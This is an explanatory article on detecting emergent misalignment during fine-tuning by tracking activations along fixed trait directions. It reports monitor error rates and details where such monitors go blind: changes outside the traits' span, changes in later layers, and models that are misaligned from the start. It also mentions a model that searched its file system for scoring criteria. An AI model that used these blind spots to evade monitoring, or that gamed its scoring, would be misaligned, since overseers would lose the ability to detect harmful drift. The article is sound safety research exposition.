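# Limits of monitoring character drift in language models with a fixed set of trait directions

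## What is a trait direction, and how does it track a model's character?

A trait direction is a direction in the space of a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) that corresponds to a behavioural trait, such as honesty or sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it shows the opposite. Some papers call it a persona vector. Developers can use trait directions to monitor a model during further training. They pick a list of traits, find a direction for each, and measure how far training moves the model along those directions. They do this because training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

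### Activations, character and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an adjustment to it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. It has 3,584 or 4,096 entries in the models that most of this section draws on. In the philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that researchers take many concepts to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers drop a perpendicular from the activation to the line along the concept's direction and measure how far along the line it lands.

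A model trained on a very large body of text can continue the words of almost any character. Developers then train it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant that users meet, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Assistant Axis*. For monitoring, a model's character is its set of stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across conversations, and a trait is one such tendency. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models. They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition and define each one by a written description and a scoring rubric. A claim that a model has become more sycophantic therefore depends on the rubric used to score sycophancy.

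Supervised fine-tuning is further training on pairs of prompts and example responses. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the example responses. Experimenters commonly score only the model's predictions of the response, not of the user's prompt, as in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

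Changing every weight is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and α is a fixed scaling number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank r = 16 needs about 131,000 numbers instead of almost 17 million. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use that rank with α = 64 and train on 1,000 examples, going through them twice. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every ten training steps, which gives 13 checkpoints per run.

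Fine-tuning could plausibly shift a model's activations along trait directions. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector to every activation. If that vector lies along a trait direction, the training does the same thing as steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Experiments are needed to determine whether real fine-tuning works this way in a given case.

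### Emergent misalignment

Most tests of trait monitors use one phenomenon. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, about everyday interpersonal matters, the model's own persona and worldview, and safety and harm. A second language model scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45 percent of the answers were misaligned, whereas the model very rarely gave such answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a random 5 percent of the examples, roughly 300, produced a slightly higher rate than using the full set.

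The answers can concern subjects far removed from the training data. *Semantic Containment* reports that models trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics. Beckmann and Butlin recount an experiment in which a model learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder, and later named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Paulo and colleagues note from earlier work that harmless versions of the same datasets produce no comparable effect, so further training alone does not cause it.

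Papers use different rules for counting misaligned responses, which affects the rates they report. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model trained on risky financial advice gives a risky answer to a question about making money quickly, that answer is not counted, because it shows only that the model learned the narrow behavior it was trained on. Paulo and colleagues apply no such filter in their headline count, and they note that their safety questions, which draw the most misaligned answers, are also the most likely to ask for advice. Some of the 45 percent might not count under the stricter rule.

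### Why developers want an internal reading

A developer could look for this change by testing behaviour at every checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues did this because they needed to know each checkpoint's true state to judge their monitor, and their procedure shows how much grading this takes. The model under test answers 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o grades each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. That makes 144 grading calls per checkpoint, 1,872 for a single short run, and about 157,000 for the 84 runs of their main experiment.

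The monitor needs no generated text. It passes 115 prompts through the model, computes seven dot products and evaluates a small prediction rule. But someone must first calibrate it by fitting the rule on fine-tuning runs whose behaviour has already been measured more slowly, from generated text. Calibration takes a lot of work, so the monitor saves effort overall only if the developer goes on to do many similar runs.

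Training loss takes even less computation to monitor, since the training software already logs it. Loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the example responses, so it falls whether the model is learning good or bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6 percent of its gradable answers are misaligned. A rule based on training loss missed 47 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 15.9 percent of the safe ones. The rule based on seven traits missed 1.8 percent and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent.

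Another reason they look at activations is that a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and activations might be less sensitive to such surface behaviour than written answers are. They have no result to support this, and they leave evaluation-aware models to future work.

### Extracting a direction

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they prepared five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) calling for the trait and five calling for its opposite. For example, the prompts for harmlessness tell the model to refuse dangerous requests and look after the user, while the opposing prompts tell it to help with anything, regardless of the harm.

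The same 30 questions follow every system prompt. They include "Is it ever okay to lie?" and a question about putting all one's savings into cryptocurrency. Five prompts times 30 questions gives 150 combinations at each pole. For each combination the researchers ran the model as far as the last token of the input, just before it would begin to answer, and recorded the activation at one chosen layer. They averaged the 150 activations from the positive pole to get h⁺ and the 150 from the negative pole to get h⁻. The trait direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length one:

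d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / |h⁺ − h⁻|

Both poles use the same questions, so most of what a question about cryptocurrency, for example, contributes to the activations should cancel in the subtraction. The system prompts' contribution remains, and it reflects their wording as well as the trait they describe. To check how much the wording matters, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts and extracted the directions again. The cosine between old and new directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) averaged 0.88. The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen 2.5 7B, which means that two directions meant to represent the same trait were about 50 degrees apart.

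To extract their directions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead have the model write answers under opposed prompts. A judge scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and they average the activations over the tokens of the answers that pass on both. Lu and colleagues use a similar method to build vectors for 275 roles. This takes more work than reading the last input token, but it confirms that the model displayed the trait, not just that it was prompted to. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that without the filter the difference of means does not recover a meaningful direction, though they are most concerned about models at a very early stage of training, which barely write coherent text. A drawback of averaging over answers is that cruel and kind answers contain different words, and some of that difference presumably ends up in the direction.

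Steering can check a direction found by either method. If adding the direction makes answers more honest and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction has something to do with honesty. Nghiem and colleagues used this test to choose the layer for each model, and had another language model judge which of two answers showed more of the trait. A score of 1 means that steering always worked as expected, while a direction with no effect would score about 0.5. Averaged over the seven traits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.69. Mistral 7B scored 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.57, so the test shows almost no effect for that model. This is acceptable to some extent for monitoring, because the direction only has to change along with the behaviour, not control it. But there is less reason to trust that a direction matches its trait name in Mistral than in Llama.

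### From a direction to a drift vector

The directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed from then on. At each checkpoint Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that put some pressure on the model, for instance by insisting that it agree. None of them mentions the traits by name. The researchers average the activations over all 115 and project the average onto each trait direction, which means taking the dot product. Then they subtract the value for the original model. If h(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k and h(0) the average before fine-tuning, the change for one trait is

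Δs = h(k) · d − h(0) · d

The list of these changes, one per trait, is the drift vector. To compare models, the researchers also divide this vector by the length of h(0), because typical activations in one model can be about 80 times as long as those in another.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have three entries and the trait set has two traits, harmlessness and sycophancy.

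For harmlessness, let the average activation be (4, 1, 2) at the positive pole and (1, 5, 2) at the negative pole. The difference is (3, −4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0). For sycophancy, let the averages be (2, 5, 5) and (2, 2, 1). The difference is (0, 3, 4), which also has length 5, so the direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

On neutral prompts the original model averages (4, 2, 4), a vector of length 6. Its harmlessness projection is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and its sycophancy projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. After some fine-tuning, the average is (4, 5, 4), and the projections are −1.6 and 6.2. Dividing the changes, −2.4 and +1.8, by the original length, 6, gives the drift vector (−0.4, +0.3), which suggests that the model has become less harmless and more sycophantic.

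An alarm needs a rule that turns drift vectors into predictions. Say that calibration produced this one:

predicted misaligned answers, in percent = 1 − 20 × (harmlessness drift) + 10 × (sycophancy drift)

With the alarm set at 6 percent, an early and a late checkpoint come out as follows.

| | Average activation | Drift vector | Predicted rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (4, 2, 4) | (0, 0) | 1% | no |
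| Early checkpoint | (4, 2.75, 4) | (−0.1, +0.075) | 3.75% | no |
| Late checkpoint | (4, 5, 4) | (−0.4, +0.3) | 12% | yes |

The real monitor has the same parts, but its main version replaces the linear rule with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It fits a separate forest for each model. It also uses the 6 percent line, which Nghiem and colleagues chose using calibration data. That line falls between 1.4 percent, or one bad answer in 72, and about 8 percent, where they consider misalignment obvious in behaviour.

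In the example, only the second entry of the activation changed, but both projections changed because both directions have a non-zero second entry. The two directions also have a cosine of −0.48, so a shift of 1 along the harmlessness direction would lower the sycophancy projection by 0.48. Real trait directions overlap too. Across the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the average cosine between a desirable trait such as harmlessness and an undesirable one such as sycophancy ranges from −0.20 to −0.45. Seven readings therefore provide fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence, and the researchers advise treating the traits as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate gauges.

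### What the method takes for granted

A drift vector is informative about a model's character only if three things hold.

The list has to contain the right traits. Nghiem and colleagues used honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, three well-known goals for AI assistants, and added four traits that safety researchers often study. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, and Lu and colleagues at one point used a list of 240 traits. These choices are all reasonable, but none comes from a theory of which traits a model can have.

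One fixed direction also has to represent each trait well. The extraction formula cannot test this, because it produces a direction whenever the averages of two sets of activations differ, even if no single trait accounts for the difference. A direction that fits the original model also has to keep fitting as fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

The monitor also represents the whole model by its mean activation over 115 neutral prompts and discards the spread. If fine-tuning shifted the activation by 10 units on one of those prompts and left the other 114 unchanged, the mean would move by less than 0.09 units. If the shift occurred only on kinds of prompts not included in the 115, the mean would not move at all.

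## How well does a fixed set of directions detect harmful fine-tuning?

The seven-trait monitor detects harmful fine-tuning very well when a new training run resembles its calibration runs. Nghiem and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, tested it on 468 checkpoints from datasets not used in calibration, and it missed four of the 217 dangerous ones. It did much worse in several tests where they changed the training method, the model or the mix of calibration data, and it failed completely on models that were already misaligned when training began.

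### The main experiment

The researchers used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets:

- programming answers with deliberate security holes
- a mostly harmless mixture that includes some compliance with harmful requests
- bad medical advice
- school mathematics problems (a dataset called GSM8K), as a harmless control

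They then tested it on three others: risky financial advice, number sequences with sinister associations, and subtly wrong professional advice on medical, legal and security matters. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which gave 48 calibration runs and 36 test runs.

Other researchers designed the number sequences to cause emergent misalignment, but these four models stayed safe throughout all 12 runs on them. All 217 dangerous checkpoints therefore come from the 24 runs on bad advice, which is too few runs to estimate a small error rate precisely.

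The table compares the seven traits with other things a developer could monitor. AUROC is the probability that the monitor predicts more misalignment for a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint than for a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the alarm threshold.

| What the monitor reads | Prediction rule | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
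|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" direction | linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total drift | random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components | linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Sparse autoencoder | linear | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
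| Size of weight changes, by layer | linear | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The prediction rule matters about as much as the traits. A linear rule using the same seven readings missed 16.6 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1 percent of the safe ones. Gradient boosting, which like a random forest combines many decision trees, missed almost as few dangerous checkpoints as the forest but raised false alarms on 11.6 percent of the safe ones, more than five times the forest's rate. The calibration data did not clearly favour the forest over gradient boosting. When the researchers held out one calibration dataset at a time, gradient boosting had the higher AUROC (0.916 against 0.889), while the forest had at most a tiny lead in accuracy. A developer who chose by AUROC would therefore have picked gradient boosting,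 despite its higher false alarm rate.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Nghiem and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to regrade the answers from the end of all 36 test runs, and its grades marked the same runs as dangerous as GPT-4o's had. They also wrote a separate behavioural test of 140 questions, graded by a different model on a different scale. The monitor's alarms matched the results of that test on 96.4 percent of checkpoints, although for Qwen the monitor missed about a fifth of the checkpoints that were dangerous by that test.

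### Comparison with other signals

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* had already suggested measuring trait directions during training to detect shifts in a model's personality. As a baseline, Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" direction from that work, using 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers per model. This direction alone missed only 3.7 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, but it flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, it missed 14.7 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 8.4 percent of the safe ones. One well-chosen direction can therefore catch most dangerous checkpoints, and the main benefit of the seven-trait set is that it catches them with few false alarms. The researchers measured the evil direction on 20 prompts rather than the full 115, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

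Total drift is the length of the change in the average activation, regardless of direction. It uses no traits, and it ranked the checkpoints slightly better than a linear rule on the seven traits. However, at the 6 percent alarm line, it missed 24 percent of the dangerous checkpoints.

Other baselines used directions derived from data. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers applied it to activation changes in the calibration runs and kept the top seven directions. A linear rule using these directions missed 18.0 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. Tree-based rules missed between 49 and 59 percent, probably because they fitted peculiarities of the calibration runs.

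A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from activations, without being given a list of traits. The one in this comparison missed between 31.8 and 41.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, depending on the rule. It had only 256 latents, and each model's version was trained for a few seconds on a small sample of activations, so the result is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. It still reached an AUROC of 0.975 with gradient boosting, which means it ranked checkpoints well and failed mainly when a fixed alarm threshold was applied.

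Choosing alignment-related traits improved detection. When the researchers instead fitted a random forest in the same way to directions for verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity, it missed 36.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. Sets of seven random directions missed 43.9 percent on average.

The monitor may not need all seven directions. The honesty direction alone missed 2.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, and honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together made as many errors as the full set. But another trio, harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. The researchers had picked that trio because it had the best worst-case performance on the calibration data. The best trios for Llama, Mistral and Qwen also had no trait in common. A developer would therefore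 have trouble safely choosing a shorter list in advance.

### The dominant axis of drift

Nghiem and colleagues also applied PCA to the 48 drift vectors from the ends of the calibration runs to see how the seven readings move together. A single axis explained 78.6 percent of the variance. Harmlessness and helpfulness have the largest weights on it, at 0.60 and 0.52. Honesty has a weight of 0.30, and power-seeking and confidence are each at about −0.30. Fine-tuning tended to move models towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

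Overlap between trait directions could create such an axis even if training moved activations at random. In the invented example from the previous section, the harmlessness and sycophancy directions had a cosine of −0.48. If training pushed activations equally often in every direction, one reading would still tend to rise when the other fell, and one axis would explain (1 + 0.48)/2, or 74 percent, of their variance. If the directions were perpendicular, it would explain 50 percent.

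The researchers checked for this in three ways. First, they replaced each real activation change with a random one of the same length and projected it onto the real trait directions. In 95 percent of 1,000 trials, the main axis explained no more than 54.5 percent of the variance, well below the observed 78.6 percent. Second, they transformed the readings to remove the effect of the overlap. The main axis still explained 67.2 to 98.3 percent of the variance within individual models, but this fell to 56.9 percent when all four models were pooled. Third, they ignored the traits and ran PCA on the full activation changes. The main axis explained 36.9 to 77.9 percent, depending on the model, whereas random changes of the same length rarely gave more than 24.2 percent in any model.

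The overlap probably inflates the 78.6 percent figure but does not account for the whole effect. Fine-tuning does push these models along a small number of directions. The axis is also stable. It barely rotated when any one calibration dataset was left out (the cosine with the original was at least 0.989) or when the three test datasets were added.

Movement along the common axis is not necessarily harmful. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems moved the readings in practically the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance along the axis is a useful warning sign. A random forest that used only this distance missed 18.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 4.8 percent of the safe ones. But two Llama runs ended up equally far along the axis, and the misalignment rate was 4.0 percent after training on insecure code and 29.2 percent after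 training on subtly wrong advice. The full monitor can separate such cases because it also uses the remaining differences among the seven readings.

### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

The mathematics problems differ from bad medical advice in subject and style as well as in harm. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran a more closely matched experiment with a dataset on extreme sports. Its answers are first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour, and the researchers had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They trained each of the four models three times on 1,000 reckless stories and three times on the safe stories for the same prompts.

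Fine-tuning on the reckless stories produced misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 percent, depending on the model. The safe stories produced rates of at most 0.5 percent but still changed the activations a lot. In Llama, the drift from the safe stories was 72 percent as large as the drift from the reckless ones, yet the monitor predicted a misalignment rate of only 3.4 percent for the safe version and 16.3 percent for the reckless one. Its accuracy therefore does not come only from measuring how much a model has changed.

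Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and falsely flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. All six misses were close to the 6 percent line. But the monitor did poorly on Qwen, missing four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. The linear rule flagged every safe checkpoint from Mistral and missed every dangerous one from Qwen, so it was useless for those models.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), an independent study, supports both the sensitivity of trait readings and the need to calibrate them. Kaplan used the Maryland team's published code on Llama 3.1 8B and a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. He fine-tuned both models on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with that share. It moved 20 percent of the way from its level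 with entirely correct answers to its level with entirely harmful ones when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 49 percent when half were, and 71 percent when three-quarters were.

Qwen3.5 can reason step by step before it answers, and a behavioural test with reasoning on, the standard setting, would have missed most of this change. In that setting, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers on questions about whether it would seek extra resources or influence. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model trained on harmful answers gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. The internal readings had indicated a real change, but asking the same questions without reasoning also revealed it.

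However, Kaplan also found that training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen3.5's power-seeking reading, and that harmful content added a further shift only about half as large. The model trained on correct advice was no more inclined to seek resources or influence than the original. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off, though, so the training was not entirely neutral. He calls the readings "sensitive but not specific" and recommends comparing each model with one trained on matched harmless data.

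This is consistent with the low false positive rate in the Maryland study, because Kaplan looked at raw readings and did not fit an alarm rule. A rule calibrated on both harmful and harmless runs can discount the drift they share. Without such a rule, a rise in a reading labelled "power-seeking" is poor evidence that a model seeks power. Small differences in raw readings are also unreliable, because repeating a training run with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20 percent of the full shift.

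### Where the monitor stopped working

The monitor depends most on having dangerous examples in its calibration data. In the main test, both datasets that made models dangerous consist of bad advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical dataset out of calibration and then tested on it, the random forest missed 85 percent of the dangerous Llama checkpoints and all of the dangerous Qwen and Gemma checkpoints.

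They then regrouped their datasets and removed all harmful advice from calibration. When calibration included the reckless sports stories instead, the monitor missed 7.6 percent of the dangerous advice checkpoints overall and 31.7 percent for Qwen. It could therefore detect a kind of harmful training absent from its calibration data. But when they removed the sports stories too, it missed 68.0 percent. It still worked for Mistral, which had 65 dangerous checkpoints left in its calibration data. Llama had three, and Qwen and Gemma had none.

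The failure occurs partly because a random forest predicts by averaging misalignment rates from its calibration data, so its prediction can never exceed the highest rate in that data. If no calibration checkpoint is above 6 percent, an alarm set at 6 percent cannot go off, whatever the trait readings are. The researchers note that removing a dataset also changes the range of drift in the calibration data, so they do not attribute the whole failure to the missing dangerous examples.

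The monitors failed less severely when the training method changed. The researchers took monitors calibrated on LoRA runs and applied them to full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The random forest missed 21.7 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised no false alarms. The activations drifted in nearly the same direction as under LoRA, but the drift levelled off within 10 steps instead of about 60. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5 percent would have cut the misses to 8.9 percent, but the researchers chose that threshold using the test labels, which a developer would not have.

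Rewording the prompts that define the traits had a similar effect. With the paraphrased prompts described in the previous section, the ranking hardly changed, but the false negative rate rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent. Developers should recalibrate even if they change only the wording of the system prompts.

A rule calibrated on the four original models gave mixed results on larger ones. On Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, it caught every dangerous checkpoint and falsely flagged 7.4 percent of the safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the calibration pool included a smaller model from the same family. The simpler linear rule missed 34.5 percent. Calibrating a new forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4 percent, still well above the miss rate in the main result.

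Long training runs required a different monitor because harmless drift accumulated over time. When the researchers trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, an alarm based only on distance along the dominant axis flagged about 69 percent of the safe checkpoints. They then added a long harmless run to the calibration data and included the number of training steps in the rule. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice and falsely flagged at most 2.8 percent of the Alpaca checkpoints in any model. Using all seven traits instead of the single axis made the alarm less reliable, and one such version flagged 95 percent of Llama's safe checkpoints.

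A monitor calibrated on safe starting models never raised an alarm when the model was misaligned from the start. Drift is zero at the first checkpoint whether the starting model is safe or dangerous, and the monitor treats zero drift as a sign of safety. After recalibration, the monitor flagged every checkpoint when the danger threshold was set at 15 percent misalignment or lower. Its best balance came with the threshold near 22 percent, where it missed 21 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10 percent of the safe ones. Developers who download a model fine-tuned by someone else therefore need to test its behaviour before relying on drift readings.

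The method takes few resources to run, but these failures mean that it takes more to calibrate. To calibrate it properly, a developer has to train deliberately harmful versions of the model, using the intended training method and starting point, and measure how they behave.

### Timing of the alarm

The monitor usually does not give warning before behaviour changes, when a warning would be especially valuable. Nghiem and colleagues compared the first alarm with the first checkpoint above 6 percent misalignment in the 24 runs that became dangerous. The alarm came earlier in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. On average it came 0.4 training steps early, which is negligible when checkpoints are ten steps apart.

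One exception was Llama's alarm, which came ten steps early on average when the training data was risky financial advice. All five false positives in the main test occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could also count as early warnings. But calibration fits the rule to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so there is no particular reason to expect the rule to predict the rate at later checkpoints. The researchers recommend using the monitor to decide which checkpoints need behavioural testing, since it takes little computation.

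### Use by developers

Published evidence that AI companies use trait directions this way is limited. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues still left it to future work to track how training data shifts a model along persona dimensions. Anthropic describes two related uses of activations in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety.

Anthropic ran one monitor during the later stages of training. It chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and found sparse autoencoder latents for them. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's activity was above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. An automated process grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and staff reviewed the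 most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it never trained the model directly on the latents.

Anthropic also ran the same text through the final model and an early version from before this later training, and measured both models' activations along persona vectors. Activations along the vectors related to rigour were higher in the final model, which fits with training that teaches a model to deliberate before acting. This comparison covers two points in training, and the transcript monitor searches for individual bad episodes, so neither tracks a fixed list of traits from checkpoint to checkpoint. Anthropic does not report false positive or false negative rates for either method that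 could be compared with the Maryland results.

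## What changes can a set of projections not see?

Projections onto a set of trait directions measure only the part of an activation change that lies along some combination of those directions. A change perpendicular to all of them leaves every reading unchanged, even if it is large and affects the model's behaviour. Activations have thousands of dimensions and a trait set covers only a few, so the projections would miss almost all of a change in a random direction. However, fine-tuning does not change activations in random directions, and trait sets detect its effects much better than the number of dimensions would suggest.

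### The span and the residual change

Put the trait directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D. For seven traits and activations of 4,096 entries, D has 4,096 rows and seven columns. The span of the trait set is the collection of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of the directions together. If Δh is the change in the average activation between the original model and a checkpoint, the seven changes in projection are the entries of DᵀΔh, and Δh splits into two perpendicular parts:

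Δh = D(DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀΔh + r

The first part is the vector in the span that lies closest to Δh. The rest, r, is the residual change. (The inverse exists as long as no direction is an exact combination of the others.) Multiplying r by Dᵀ gives

Dᵀr = DᵀΔh − (DᵀD)(DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀΔh = 0

so the residual change contributes nothing to any reading. Two checkpoints that differ only in r have the same drift vector. No prediction rule can tell them apart, because the drift vector is all that the rule receives.

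The invented model from the first section gives a small example of this. Its directions were (0.6, −0.8, 0) for harmlessness and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for sycophancy, and its original average activation was (4, 2, 4). Suppose training moves the average to (5.6, 3.2, 3.1). The harmlessness projection is still 0.8 and the sycophancy projection is still 4.4, so the drift vector is (0, 0) and the alarm stays off. But the average activation has moved by about 2.2 units, more than a third of its original length. The late checkpoint that set off the alarm also had a residual change, since its average activation moved by (0, 3, 0) and about 30 percent of the squared length of that change lies outside the span of the two directions.

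A direction outside the span of the trait directions can still affect behaviour, because later layers can respond to any component of an activation, including those the developer has not named.

### Changes after the measured layer

A monitor that reads one layer also misses changes to later layers. Nghiem and colleagues read layer 14 in Llama and Mistral, layer 16 in Qwen and layer 21 in Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so more than half come after layer 14. The activation at layer 14 depends only on the prompt and the weights up to that layer. If fine-tuning changed only later layers, the drift vector would be zero on every prompt, however much the model's answers had changed.

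Ordinary LoRA training adjusts layers throughout the model, so an exact zero is unlikely, but a developer who freezes the early layers to save memory could come close to it. A monitor that averages over the tokens of a generated answer could pick up some late-layer changes indirectly, unlike one that stops at the last input token. Late-layer changes affect which words the model writes, and those words then pass through the early layers. However, this monitor would need generated text, which the other does not.

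Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the monitor at four candidate layers in each of four models. For the fine-tuning they studied, the choice of layer made little difference in Llama and Gemma, where AUROC varied by at most 0.013. AUROC fell further at some of the other layers in Mistral and Qwen.

### What a random change would look like

Suppose that a change is equally likely to point in any direction. Choose 4,096 perpendicular axes so that the first seven lie in the span of seven perpendicular trait directions. No axis is special to a random change, so on average each one receives 1/4,096 of its squared length. The expected share in the span is therefore

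7 / 4,096 ≈ 0.17 percent

In a 4,096-dimensional space, 240 independent directions capture on average 240/4,096, or about 5.9 percent, of the squared length of a random change. Capturing half would take 2,048 directions. A random change of length 100 would typically move each projection by only about 1.6.

The results in the previous section show that fine-tuning did not work like this in the training runs studied so far. If it did, trait monitoring would be nearly hopeless, and adding traits would hardly help. One reason monitoring worked is that harmful fine-tuning seems to move activations in similar directions from run to run. Even a small projection is useful if it grows with the drift and is similar each time, because calibration can fit a rule to its scale. Nghiem and colleagues tested monitors built on seven random directions. These directions should capture only about 0.2 percent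 of the squared length of any given drift, yet the monitors caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints on average.

The alignment-related traits did far better, so the drift must also correlate with them. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a possible explanation, their "gateway" hypothesis, in which a persona direction controls access to many patterns of reasoning already in the model's weights. Shifting the model along that direction would efficiently make many kinds of harmful answer more likely, and training would produce this shift before it produced a separate change for each kind. If so, harmful drift would tend to fall along persona directions because the original model already uses them. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect this when training builds a new behaviour from scratch.

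There is less evidence about how many dimensions real drift occupies. Nghiem and colleagues report that five principal components explain 96.9 to 99.5 percent of the variance in the full activation changes. This is weak evidence that drift is confined to a few dimensions, because each model contributed only 12 changes, from four datasets with three random seeds each. If the seeds made no difference, the 12 changes would occupy at most four dimensions, and five components would explain all the variance even if the four datasets pushed the model in completely unrelated directions. The study's random comparison redraws each run separately, so it does not correct for agreement between seeds.

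The first component's share is more informative, but the same problem affects it. Four perpendicular drifts of equal length would give the first component a share of about 33 percent, and the observed share was 36.9 percent for Mistral and 77.9 percent for Gemma. The stability of the dominant drift axis is better evidence for a common direction. But that axis was calculated from the seven readings, so its stability is not evidence about the residual change.

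### The Assistant Axis study

Lu and colleagues investigated how many dimensions describe the differences between the characters a model can play, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They combined every prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role.

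A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the answering model fully became the character, showed some of the character's attributes but still identified as an AI, or did not play the role. The researchers averaged middle-layer activations separately over the full and partial performances, discarding any group with fewer than ten answers. This left 377 to 463 role vectors per model, from which they subtracted the mean before applying PCA.

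They also repeated the procedure for 240 traits, using opposed prompts for each.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variance | Components for 70% of trait variance |
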